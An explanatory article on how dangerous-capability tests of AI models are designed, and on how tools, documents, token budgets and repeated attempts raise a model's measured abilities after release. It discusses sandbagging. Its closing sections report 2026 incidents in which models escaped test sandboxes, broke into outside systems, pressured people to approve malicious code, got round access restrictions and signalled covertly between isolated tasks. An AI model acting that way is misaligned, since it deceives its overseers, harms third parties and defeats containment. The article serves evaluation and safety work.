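# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities when search and tools extend them after release

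## What a test before release can and cannot establish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack or the production of a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside organisations run some of them. The large developers have published policies that link release to the results. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, followed in December.

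Language models used to be mostly for chatting. They now browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks unaided, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the third version of its policy. A developer may therefore test a model in March and release it in April, and by October users may be running it with documents and tools that nobody had in March. Anyone who runs or judges such a test needs to know how far the March result still applies in October.

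### Thresholds and the decisions that follow

A model can explain uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuge, so an impressive skill is not necessarily a dangerous one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, therefore focuses on what a model enables a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. The answer may be different for a novice than for a state laboratory that already has staff, money and equipment. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Alignment testing is separate and examines whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A model that passes such a test can still be dangerous if a criminal uses it.

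A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or stops a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human involvement.

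These thresholds are described in words, so OpenAI chooses in advance, for each automated test, a score at which the model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the scores in a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and deeper evidence such as laboratory studies. The company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

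Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has comparable thresholds, including one for systems that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's planned response includes classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users and security against theft of the model. If a test underestimates a model's capabilities, the model can be released without these protections.

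### The model and the system around it

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input text into an output. The developer freezes them when training ends, and ordinary use does not change them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a deployed product as fixed weights inside a wrapper of instructions, tools, retrieval and stored memory. A model's scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Retrieval means bringing outside information into a model's working text while it runs, by search, browsing or supplied documents.

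Suppose a user asks whether a car has a safety recall. The scaffold places the question in the working text, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a search request. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the working text. The model then reads the updated text and writes either an answer or another request. The model's weights don't change during this process, but its answer may rest on a page that the manufacturer published that morning.

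Search and tools can raise scores substantially. Lin cites work on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, in which retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0% over the same model without it. In genomics, a model with access to public databases scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, though this is weaker evidence because the comparison is between different models. Lin advises evaluating the deployed configuration. That seems right, but there is no single configuration to evaluate on the day of release. The developer has its own product, and customers will build others, some with tools the developer has never seen.

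### Four things behind a score

For a given set of tasks, a model's score depends on four things:

*score = f(weights, scaffold and tools, documents reachable on a given date, token budget)*

The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on one task, so it is a measure of effort. Prompts and sampling settings count here as part of the scaffold. The weights are fixed at release, but everything else can change and does so in ordinary use. The tools change when an office connects its assistant to the staff calendar, and the assistant can now book a meeting it could previously only suggest. The available documents change when a railway publishes its winter timetable, and the model can now answer a question about Sunday trains that had no answer last week. The token budget changes when a couple planning a holiday let the model work for an hour instead of a minute, and it compares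 forty hotels instead of three.

Even a model's weights can change after release if the developer publishes them, because other people can then train the model further. This is why OpenAI's framework calls for testers to fine-tune a model themselves when its weights will be public.

Testers can study one term by holding the others constant. In a closed-book test, the model attempts the tasks without retrieval, and in an open-book test, it attempts the same tasks with retrieval. The retrieval gain is the open-book score minus the closed-book score, with everything else held equal. To keep the documents from changing between runs, testers can have the model search a frozen corpus, a fixed set of stored documents, instead of the live web.

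*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; if those runs are counted as wrong, the difference is 14 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the 28-point difference combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found the opposite.

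A test score is hard to interpret when it is reported without the test conditions. As *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues, a capability claim that omits how the testers got that performance from the model is really a claim about a particular test setup.

### Elicitation gap and capability drift

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test. A released model can do better than its test score because the tester fell short at elicitation, or because search and tools extended the model's capabilities after the test. The two causes are easy to confuse because they have the same result.

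In an invented example, a developer tests a model before release, and it scores 30% on a set of hacking tasks. With the best scaffold, documents and budget available at the time, the same model would have reached 40%. A year later, with newer tools and publications, the same weights can reach at most 55%.

The elicitation gap is the best performance obtainable at the time of the test minus the performance measured. If a model scores 30 points when the best obtainable score is 40, the gap is 10 points. Capability drift is the change in the best obtainable performance after release, with the model's weights unchanged. If the best obtainable score rises from 40 to 55, the drift is 15 points. Drift can also be negative if a useful website closes or a vendor withdraws a tool.

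The distinction affects what a developer could have done. If the policy required stronger safeguards at 35%, the release decision was wrong at the time, and a more careful test would have shown it. If the threshold was 50%, the decision was right at the time, and even a more careful test could not have measured what came later. Developers can close the gap with more effort before release, but to handle drift they need a safety margin, new tests, or both.

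If a model scores 30% at release and 55% a year later, it is hard in practice to tell how much of the 25-point rise was already obtainable at release. The scores alone are not enough. Evaluators would have to rerun the original weights with only the tools and documents available on the release date.

Even a model's developer can fail to elicit its full capabilities in testing. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes this disclosure and its judgement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

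### Why a failed attempt proves so little

If a model succeeds at a task even once, under any arrangement of scaffold, documents and budget, the test has shown that it can do the task. Failures cannot show that the model is unable to do it, because a test tries only a handful of arrangements and the model might succeed under one that nobody has tried.

A success needs checking because the model may have guessed, or it may have found the test's questions or answers online during the test (search-time contamination). Even a genuine success may not carry over well outside the test. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it may do less well in a real attack, where the tasks are different.

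That last example comes from Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), where they base a policy argument on the asymmetry. They argue that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. A tester could establish an upper bound only by knowing that no better elicitation was possible, and there is no principled way to know that.

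Their main case is GPT-4 Turbo. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. About two months later, Google's Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. The scaffold accounts for the rise from 5% to 71%, and a larger budget of attempts accounts for the rest. Two months is little time for drift, so nearly all of the rise looks like an elicitation gap.

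Barnett and Thiergart also point out that models can learn from the text they are given. A model that has some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the missing ones while it runs, and testers find it hard to predict when that will happen. Search gives a model the kind of text it could learn those skills from.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. Where the worry is misuse by people, testers only need to get more out of a model than any attacker could, not discover everything it could ever do. If they meet that bar, their failure to find a dangerous capability is evidence that attackers would not find it either. Testers can have real advantages, such as versions of the model that do not refuse and permission to fine-tune. But Barnett and Thiergart judge that current evaluations do not meet this bar, and testers would lose their advantage if someone stole the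 weights. The advantage also shrinks over time, because later attackers will have newer documents and tools.

A model might also fail on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, since a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. By that argument, pressing the same model harder does not help, although a more discerning evaluator can. Cooperation would not remove drift, however, because even an entirely honest model cannot use documents during the test that have not been written yet.

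This argument may be too strong, because failure on even the easy parts of a task is surely some evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic used to reason this way about biology. In February 2026 it wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", which implies that failing them had once supported such an argument. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that 5% also looked comfortably low. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried seriously to raise it, and only for the tools and documents they had.

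OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities. The company's advisory group may still decide that a model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action, but the test scores alone cannot justify that judgement.

### What a lower bound is good for

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, so safeguards must cover at least the abilities the test demonstrated. A developer must act by the time a test demonstrates a dangerous ability, if not sooner. The result also gives companies and governments shared evidence to argue from. Barnett and Thiergart recommend that developers commit to halting when a model reaches a threshold on a capability test, until they can make a principled case for safety. They also recommend setting these thresholds much lower than if tests were reliable. They do not want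 tests to be the only trigger for precautions, because a model may become dangerous before any test shows it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that early results meant it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Although it had not shown this, it restricted the model's network and tool access and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security rules.

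Astra's successes proved what it could do. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI then declared that Astra met the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access", a condition that concerns the system around the weights. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later with stronger protections. It planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first.

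## Choosing the tools, documents and effort to test with

OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold with the right tools and access. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers, notes that elicitation covers everything from carefully worded prompts to external tools. Before a test, the tester chooses the assumed user, the tools and level of access, the documents, the token budget and the number of attempts. The tester also decides whether the model may refuse and whether to fine-tune it first. A poor choice on any of these can lower the score, and the result looks the same as a lack of ability.

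### The assumed user

The tester has to decide which kind of user the test should represent, because the choice of tools, documents and effort depends on it. A student with a chat subscription will probably type questions and copy out the answers. A criminal gang with two good programmers can write its own scaffold, rent computers and leave a model running for a week.

No test can include every possible attacker, so developers use a red team, a group of people who try to misuse the model in the attackers' place. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for, those attackers should get no more out of the model than the red team did. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists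 and is probably more skilled. If this team fails to misuse the model, that is evidence that lone wolves would fail too, but poor evidence that an intelligence service would.

Barnett and Thiergart allowed this exception in principle but doubted that current evaluations qualify for it. Redwood is more hopeful and treats the matter as a comparison of labour and skill. Even a successful comparison covers only the tested tasks, so the tester must still extrapolate from them to real harm.

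The argument also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed, so it fails when methods keep improving. No red team can match the whole research community, which produces better scaffolds and training techniques.

Redwood proposes that the developer either forecast how much capabilities will improve or divide the deployment into short periods and repeat the test in each one. Each time, the red team can read the same published research as the attackers, so the comparison is fair again. Forecasting seems harder, because the developer would have to foresee jumps like the one that Project Naptime's scaffold gave GPT-4 Turbo. Repeated testing works only if the model stays on the developer's secure servers. If the weights are public, a later test may reveal a danger when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

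### A common unit for enhancements

How much could later users add? Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed the techniques that people were then using to improve finished models. They sorted them into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something new, such as a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the input, for example by adding solved examples.
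- Scaffolding enhancements organise the model's work, for instance by dividing a job among several copies.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and pick one.
- Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning.

Davidson and colleagues converted gains on different tests into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz represent different amounts of progress. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an enhancement. To find it, a researcher tests a model trained with compute *C*, first without the enhancement and then with it. The researcher then estimates *C′*, the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach the enhanced score, and calculates the gain as *C′/C*.

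Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 points to a test score, and that a new tool adds 6. The tool is then worth six eighths of a tenfold increase, on a logarithmic scale:

*compute-equivalent gain = 10^(6/8) ≈ 5.6*

A developer without the tool would need about 5.6 times the training compute to reach the same score. On a test where tenfold compute adds only 4 points, the same 6-point gain would be equivalent to 10^(6/4), or about 32, times the training compute. So a large figure may mean that the enhancement is powerful, or only that extra training does little to raise scores on that test.

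Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute. However, an enhanced model could need much more compute to run. A method that generated 100 solutions and submitted the best-rated one used about 200 times as much compute per answer.

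These figures are now out of date. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Current models also reason step by step without being prompted to, so part of what was an enhancement in 2023 is now trained into the model. The cost figures still help when considering the assumed user, because far more people can afford 1% of the cost of a training run than the full cost.

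### Tools and scaffold

For a misuse test, a sensible starting point is to give the model every tool that the assumed user could connect. A model that cannot run code has to get a program right without testing it, while one with a code tool can run the program, read the error message and try again. Without search, a model has only what it learned in training and what the tester supplied, so it may fail just because it lacks one manual page.

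The scaffold is harder to choose, because there are many and nobody knows in advance which one suits a new model. Starace's 28-point difference for Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that the choice can matter a lot, but results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, suggest that it sometimes hardly matters. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Sceptics had objected that METR's own simple scaffolds gave results that were too low.

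METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial scaffolds with ReAct, a plain loop of acting and observing, and Triframe, which proposes several actions and rates them before taking one. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 ran in Triframe and OpenAI's Codex. METR resampled the results at random many times to see how often each commercial scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

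METR also read the runs where a commercial scaffold had done much worse than expected. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of a stray space or line break, and METR rescored those runs. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of them with a script that didn't print the results. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it proceeds, so the products may be less suited to running alone. A tester who looks only at the scores could mistake these problems for limits of the model.

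*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found modest differences in scores, with pass rates for the same model staying within 8 percentage points across scaffolds. But the number of tokens (pieces of text, typically short words or parts of words) used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Under a tight token budget, that gap could easily lower the score of the scaffold that uses more tokens, because it would run out first. METR's runs had budgets of 8 million tokens or more, which may be part of the reason the scaffolds scored about the same. Since the evidence does not show beforehand which models will be sensitive to the choice of scaffold, it makes sense to try a few on a sample of tasks and use the best one for the full test.

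### Documents and skill packages

Written instructions can also make a model more capable. A skill package is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference material, that the model can open through its scaffold when needed. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without human-written packages. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the packages to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

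The gains were largest in fields where models probably had less relevant know-how from training. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points and cybersecurity tasks 18.9, while software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics 9.7. Natural science and cybersecurity are two of the fields that matter most for dangerous-capability evaluations, and both were near the top. However, the benchmark has only 14 science tasks and 7 cybersecurity tasks, and none were chosen to represent severe harm.

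Packages also changed how much the scaffold mattered. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold. With them, it scored 61.2% and 53.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern, but GPT-5.5 did not. A tester who chooses a scaffold before adding documents may therefore choose one that performs worse with them.

The average of 16.6 points may be too high. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which packages made no measurable difference, so the benchmark favours tasks where they help. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked the tasks' source code and found three tasks in which the grader enforced a requirement that appeared in the package but not in the task's instructions. One of these tasks asked for a distance between earthquakes and plate boundaries. The grader accepted only answers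 within 0.01 km of its own, and only the package named the map projection that gave that result.

Zhang and Long worked from a somewhat different set of runs, in which the average gain was 17.6 points. Leaving out the three tasks reduced it to 15.3. Of the 83 tasks that they could examine, 30 showed a statistically significant improvement and none showed a significant loss, though with at most three runs per condition, they could have detected only large losses. They also found that OpenHands made 48 built-in packages available to the model in many runs, including four of the six supposedly package-free runs that they could check.

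Other kinds of documents seem to do much less. Many software projects now include a context file, a note that tells coding agents how the project is laid out and how to work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on real programming tasks with and without such files. Model-written files lowered success by 0.5% on one benchmark and 2% on another, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. These changes were all small enough to be chance, but model-written files raised costs by at least 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable benefit in three Python projects, though the study was too small to rule out a gain of several points.

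The two sets of results are compatible. An agent can read a project's code, so a description of the layout adds little, but a good skill package contains expert knowledge that the agent cannot find in its working environment. A tester who supplies generic background documents and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about what a specialist's instructions would do. Who writes the package also matters. When Li and colleagues had models write their own packages first, the models scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no package. They sometimes failed to find what they had written, or wrote confident mistakes. On this evidence, an attacker who lacks expertise cannot make up for it by asking the model to write a package, but could use one that an expert has published. Li and colleagues counted about two million packages in public collections, and people can add more long after a model's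 release.

### The token budget

Agents use tokens to read, reason, run tools and correct mistakes. If the token budget runs out before an agent finishes, the task counts as a failure. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limit in an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, summarised the earlier work when the text grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget to the larger one.

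| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
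| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models varied widely around the two large averages, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The budget may still matter in software, even though the gains there were small, because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. In medicine, by contrast, every model stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens.

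Small token budgets understate capability most in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons, here the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

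Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also use large budgets better than older ones did, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

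AISI found that each doubling of the token budget in these tests adds about the same number of points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 3 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 13 points, because it is a little over four doublings. Another 13 points would take a budget of a billion tokens. The cost of a thorough test therefore grows very quickly, but a patient attacker can pay it too. In a study of two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill. A test of what a novice with money could do should allow for this improvement.

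In one of its series of measurements, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens and gives them a simple scaffold. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. This is acceptable for comparing models over time, but a developer deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold should not rely on the resulting number.

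A tester can check whether a budget is large enough by raising it and seeing whether the score changes. When METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. AISI started from a much lower budget and used different tasks, which may explain why its results changed so much more. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the tester can use, the report should include the whole curve of score against budget, as McFadyen and colleagues and AISI both recommend.

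### The number of attempts

Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25%. The chance that three of those runs, picked at random, all failed is (9 × 8 × 7)/(12 × 11 × 10), or 38%, so its pass@3 is 62%. Testing with a single attempt can therefore make an ability look rare when an attacker with a few hours to retry could rely on it.

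There is no standard number of attempts per task. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier cybersecurity tests used 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 for o1 in the British and American institutes' test.

Whether many attempts are realistic depends on the target. An attacker can work on a copied program file for as long as necessary and will know at once when an attack succeeds, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing targets that an attacker can reset separately from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. For targets that can be reset, they advise increasing the number of attempts and the steps in each attempt until the score stops rising, and showing that it has stopped.

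One experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small model with public weights, on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The experiment then tested five ways an attacker could improve the agent without outside help: more attempts, more steps per attempt, rewriting the prompt after each failure, fine-tuning, and redesigning the scaffold. The best method was to have the model read its last failed run and revise its own prompt before trying again. With 8 hours on one advanced chip, at a cost of less than $36, this raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

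Part of that rise comes from comparing one attempt with many, and the exercises were easy. But the experiment excluded web browsing and all other outside sources, so it didn't measure what retrieval might have added.

Feedback makes repeated attempts more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but 9.3 when it did not. Even the lower figure may overstate the benefit for a user who cannot recognise the correct answer, because the study gave credit if any submission was correct (pass@k). When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. A high pass@k is therefore more worrying for software attacks, where success is easy to check, than for advice that a novice has no quick way to check.

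### Refusals and fine-tuning

A model that refuses to help with an attack fails the task, even if it could have completed it. But an attacker may find a wording that gets past the refusal, or may steal the weights and train the refusals away. Testers therefore ask the developer to provide a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse, and to switch off any classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

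A helpful-only model may still do less than it could. Redwood Research lists several possible reasons, including a leftover aversion to harmful tasks and a habit of imitating how a human would work when the model has better methods. The aversion would probably show up on many tasks, so the developer can remove it by including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, is harder to remove because a model might do it only on the few tasks that matter most. Redwood thought models were not yet capable of such selective sandbagging when it wrote its analysis, but testers need to check this again for every new generation.

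The remaining choice is whether to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. Fine-tuning can uncover skills that prompting misses, and it can train out some sandbagging if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. But a tester can fine-tune too little or too much. Wei and colleagues had the model practise on 54 other exercises, then trained it on its 33 successful runs. After five passes through those runs, it did better on the test exercises however many attempts it was allowed. After ten passes, its answers had become less varied, so repeated attempts helped it less.

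Fine-tuning alone cannot settle whether a model is sandbagging. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks that uses five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on one of the test tasks, the training does not target that behaviour. Training on human demonstrations has another weakness. Models often succeed by working differently from people, so teaching a model to work like a human could make it perform worse. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.

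If users can reach a model only through a chat window, a fine-tuned version may be more capable than anything they could obtain. Testing a fine-tuned version is easier to justify when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, publishes the model's weights or has reason to fear their theft.

### What outside evaluators receive

Developers can make all these choices freely when they test their own models, but outside evaluators depend on what the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send in text and read the output. Depending on the agreement, they may also get a helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets them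 fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access lets them fully inspect and change the internals.

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, so they cannot fine-tune the model. They may also know little about the product that users will receive. Charnock and colleagues describe levels of disclosure that range from sharing the standing instructions and the list of tools to also sharing the design of the scaffold and how the system filters outside documents. Developers have reasons to hold back, since a leak could help competitors or attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a model that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with monitored access, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

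Time is just as scarce. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and try basic prompting, but they usually cannot build a scaffold for the new model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Longer access can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so evaluators end up testing a version that nobody will use.

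By Redwood's standard, a few testers with a week and no fine-tuning are a weak substitute for attackers who will have months. Their failure to find danger deserves less weight, though any danger they do find counts as much as anyone else's finding. The developer may also control what they publish. For example, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

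## Running search tests without the live internet

Most people who use a released model let it search the live web, so the most realistic open-book test would do the same. But a model set up to show its full ability is the riskiest kind to connect, because it runs without refusals or classifiers and gets a large token budget and many attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. If such a model damages a practice network, the tester can restore it from a copy, but the tester can't do that for a stranger's server.

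### The incidents of 2026 and the companies' response

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. OpenAI learned of a similar incident from Irregular, a company that tests its models, and Meta disclosed one too, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) in the US Congress. The Anthropic, Irregular and Meta tests went wrong because configuration mistakes had left them connected to the internet. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before the model created false identities and tried to pressure people into approving malicious code. In September, another OpenAI model got online during a training run.

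Such events are rare in any single run. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access and found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. But developers run these evaluations many thousands of times, and a single run can last more than a day.

At the end of August, Anthropic made "no internet access" the default for cyber evaluations, both its own and those of outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. On 9 October it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

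Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the same day, describes lesser misbehaviour in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, but these cases suggest that a rule for cyber evaluations alone might not be enough, because a model can also do harm on an ordinary website while trying to finish an ordinary task.

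On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models now train on a cached copy of the web, which they can browse and search, and that this will continue until better safeguards exist. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes stronger containment for evaluations, but the ban on live access, as Constantin reports it, applies to training. Neither company's decision removes web access for customers, so Anthropic's internal evaluations now lack the live web access that its released models have. Whatever replaces the live web in those evaluations has to make up for that.

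### Sealing the environment

A rule against live access would not have prevented most of the incidents, because those tests were already supposed to be offline. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testers to check the configuration before every evaluation and to allow only one outside connection, to the model itself. Before the real runs, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox (the isolated computing environment) and try to escape under close human supervision. During the runs, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes beyond the test's limits.

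OpenAI tested its new isolation measures in a similar way, at much larger scale. Teams of its strongest models used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get online or pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. Some escaped from their virtual machines, and others found hidden ways to signal to each other. OpenAI fixed flaws and added monitoring, but it expects future models to find more flaws. Constantin notes that full isolation is not yet possible, because tests need some outside connections to run and staff need them to monitor the tests.

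Anthropic also tells testers to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. When a task has no permitted solution, agents tend to look for one that isn't permitted. This can happen when measuring retrieval gain, because closed-book runs withhold documents on purpose and may leave some tasks impossible. Those runs therefore need containment at least as strong as the open-book runs.

### A frozen corpus with its own search index

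BrowseComp-Plus is a good example of how to build a frozen corpus. It starts from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned it into an offline test in four steps:

1. For each question, they used a model to find web pages that supported the known answer, and people checked that the pages really did so.
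2. They broke the question into simpler ones, searched the web for those, and kept the results as distractors. These pages look relevant but do not settle the answer.
3. They pooled everything into one corpus of about 100,000 documents, with 830 questions that the corpus could support.
4. They built a search index over the corpus and gave the model a tool that queries it.

When a test uses a fixed set of documents instead of the live web, every model searches the same documents, even in a rerun next year. The test's builders know which documents hold the evidence, so they can remove them and see how the score changes. They can also keep out pages that print the test's answers, which a model might find on the live web.

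Test results depend on the search index as well as the documents. With the same documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions when the search tool matched keywords and 70.1% when it used a newer method that compares texts by meaning. A tester who freezes the documents but changes the index between runs has not held retrieval constant. A weak index can also make a dangerous model look safe.

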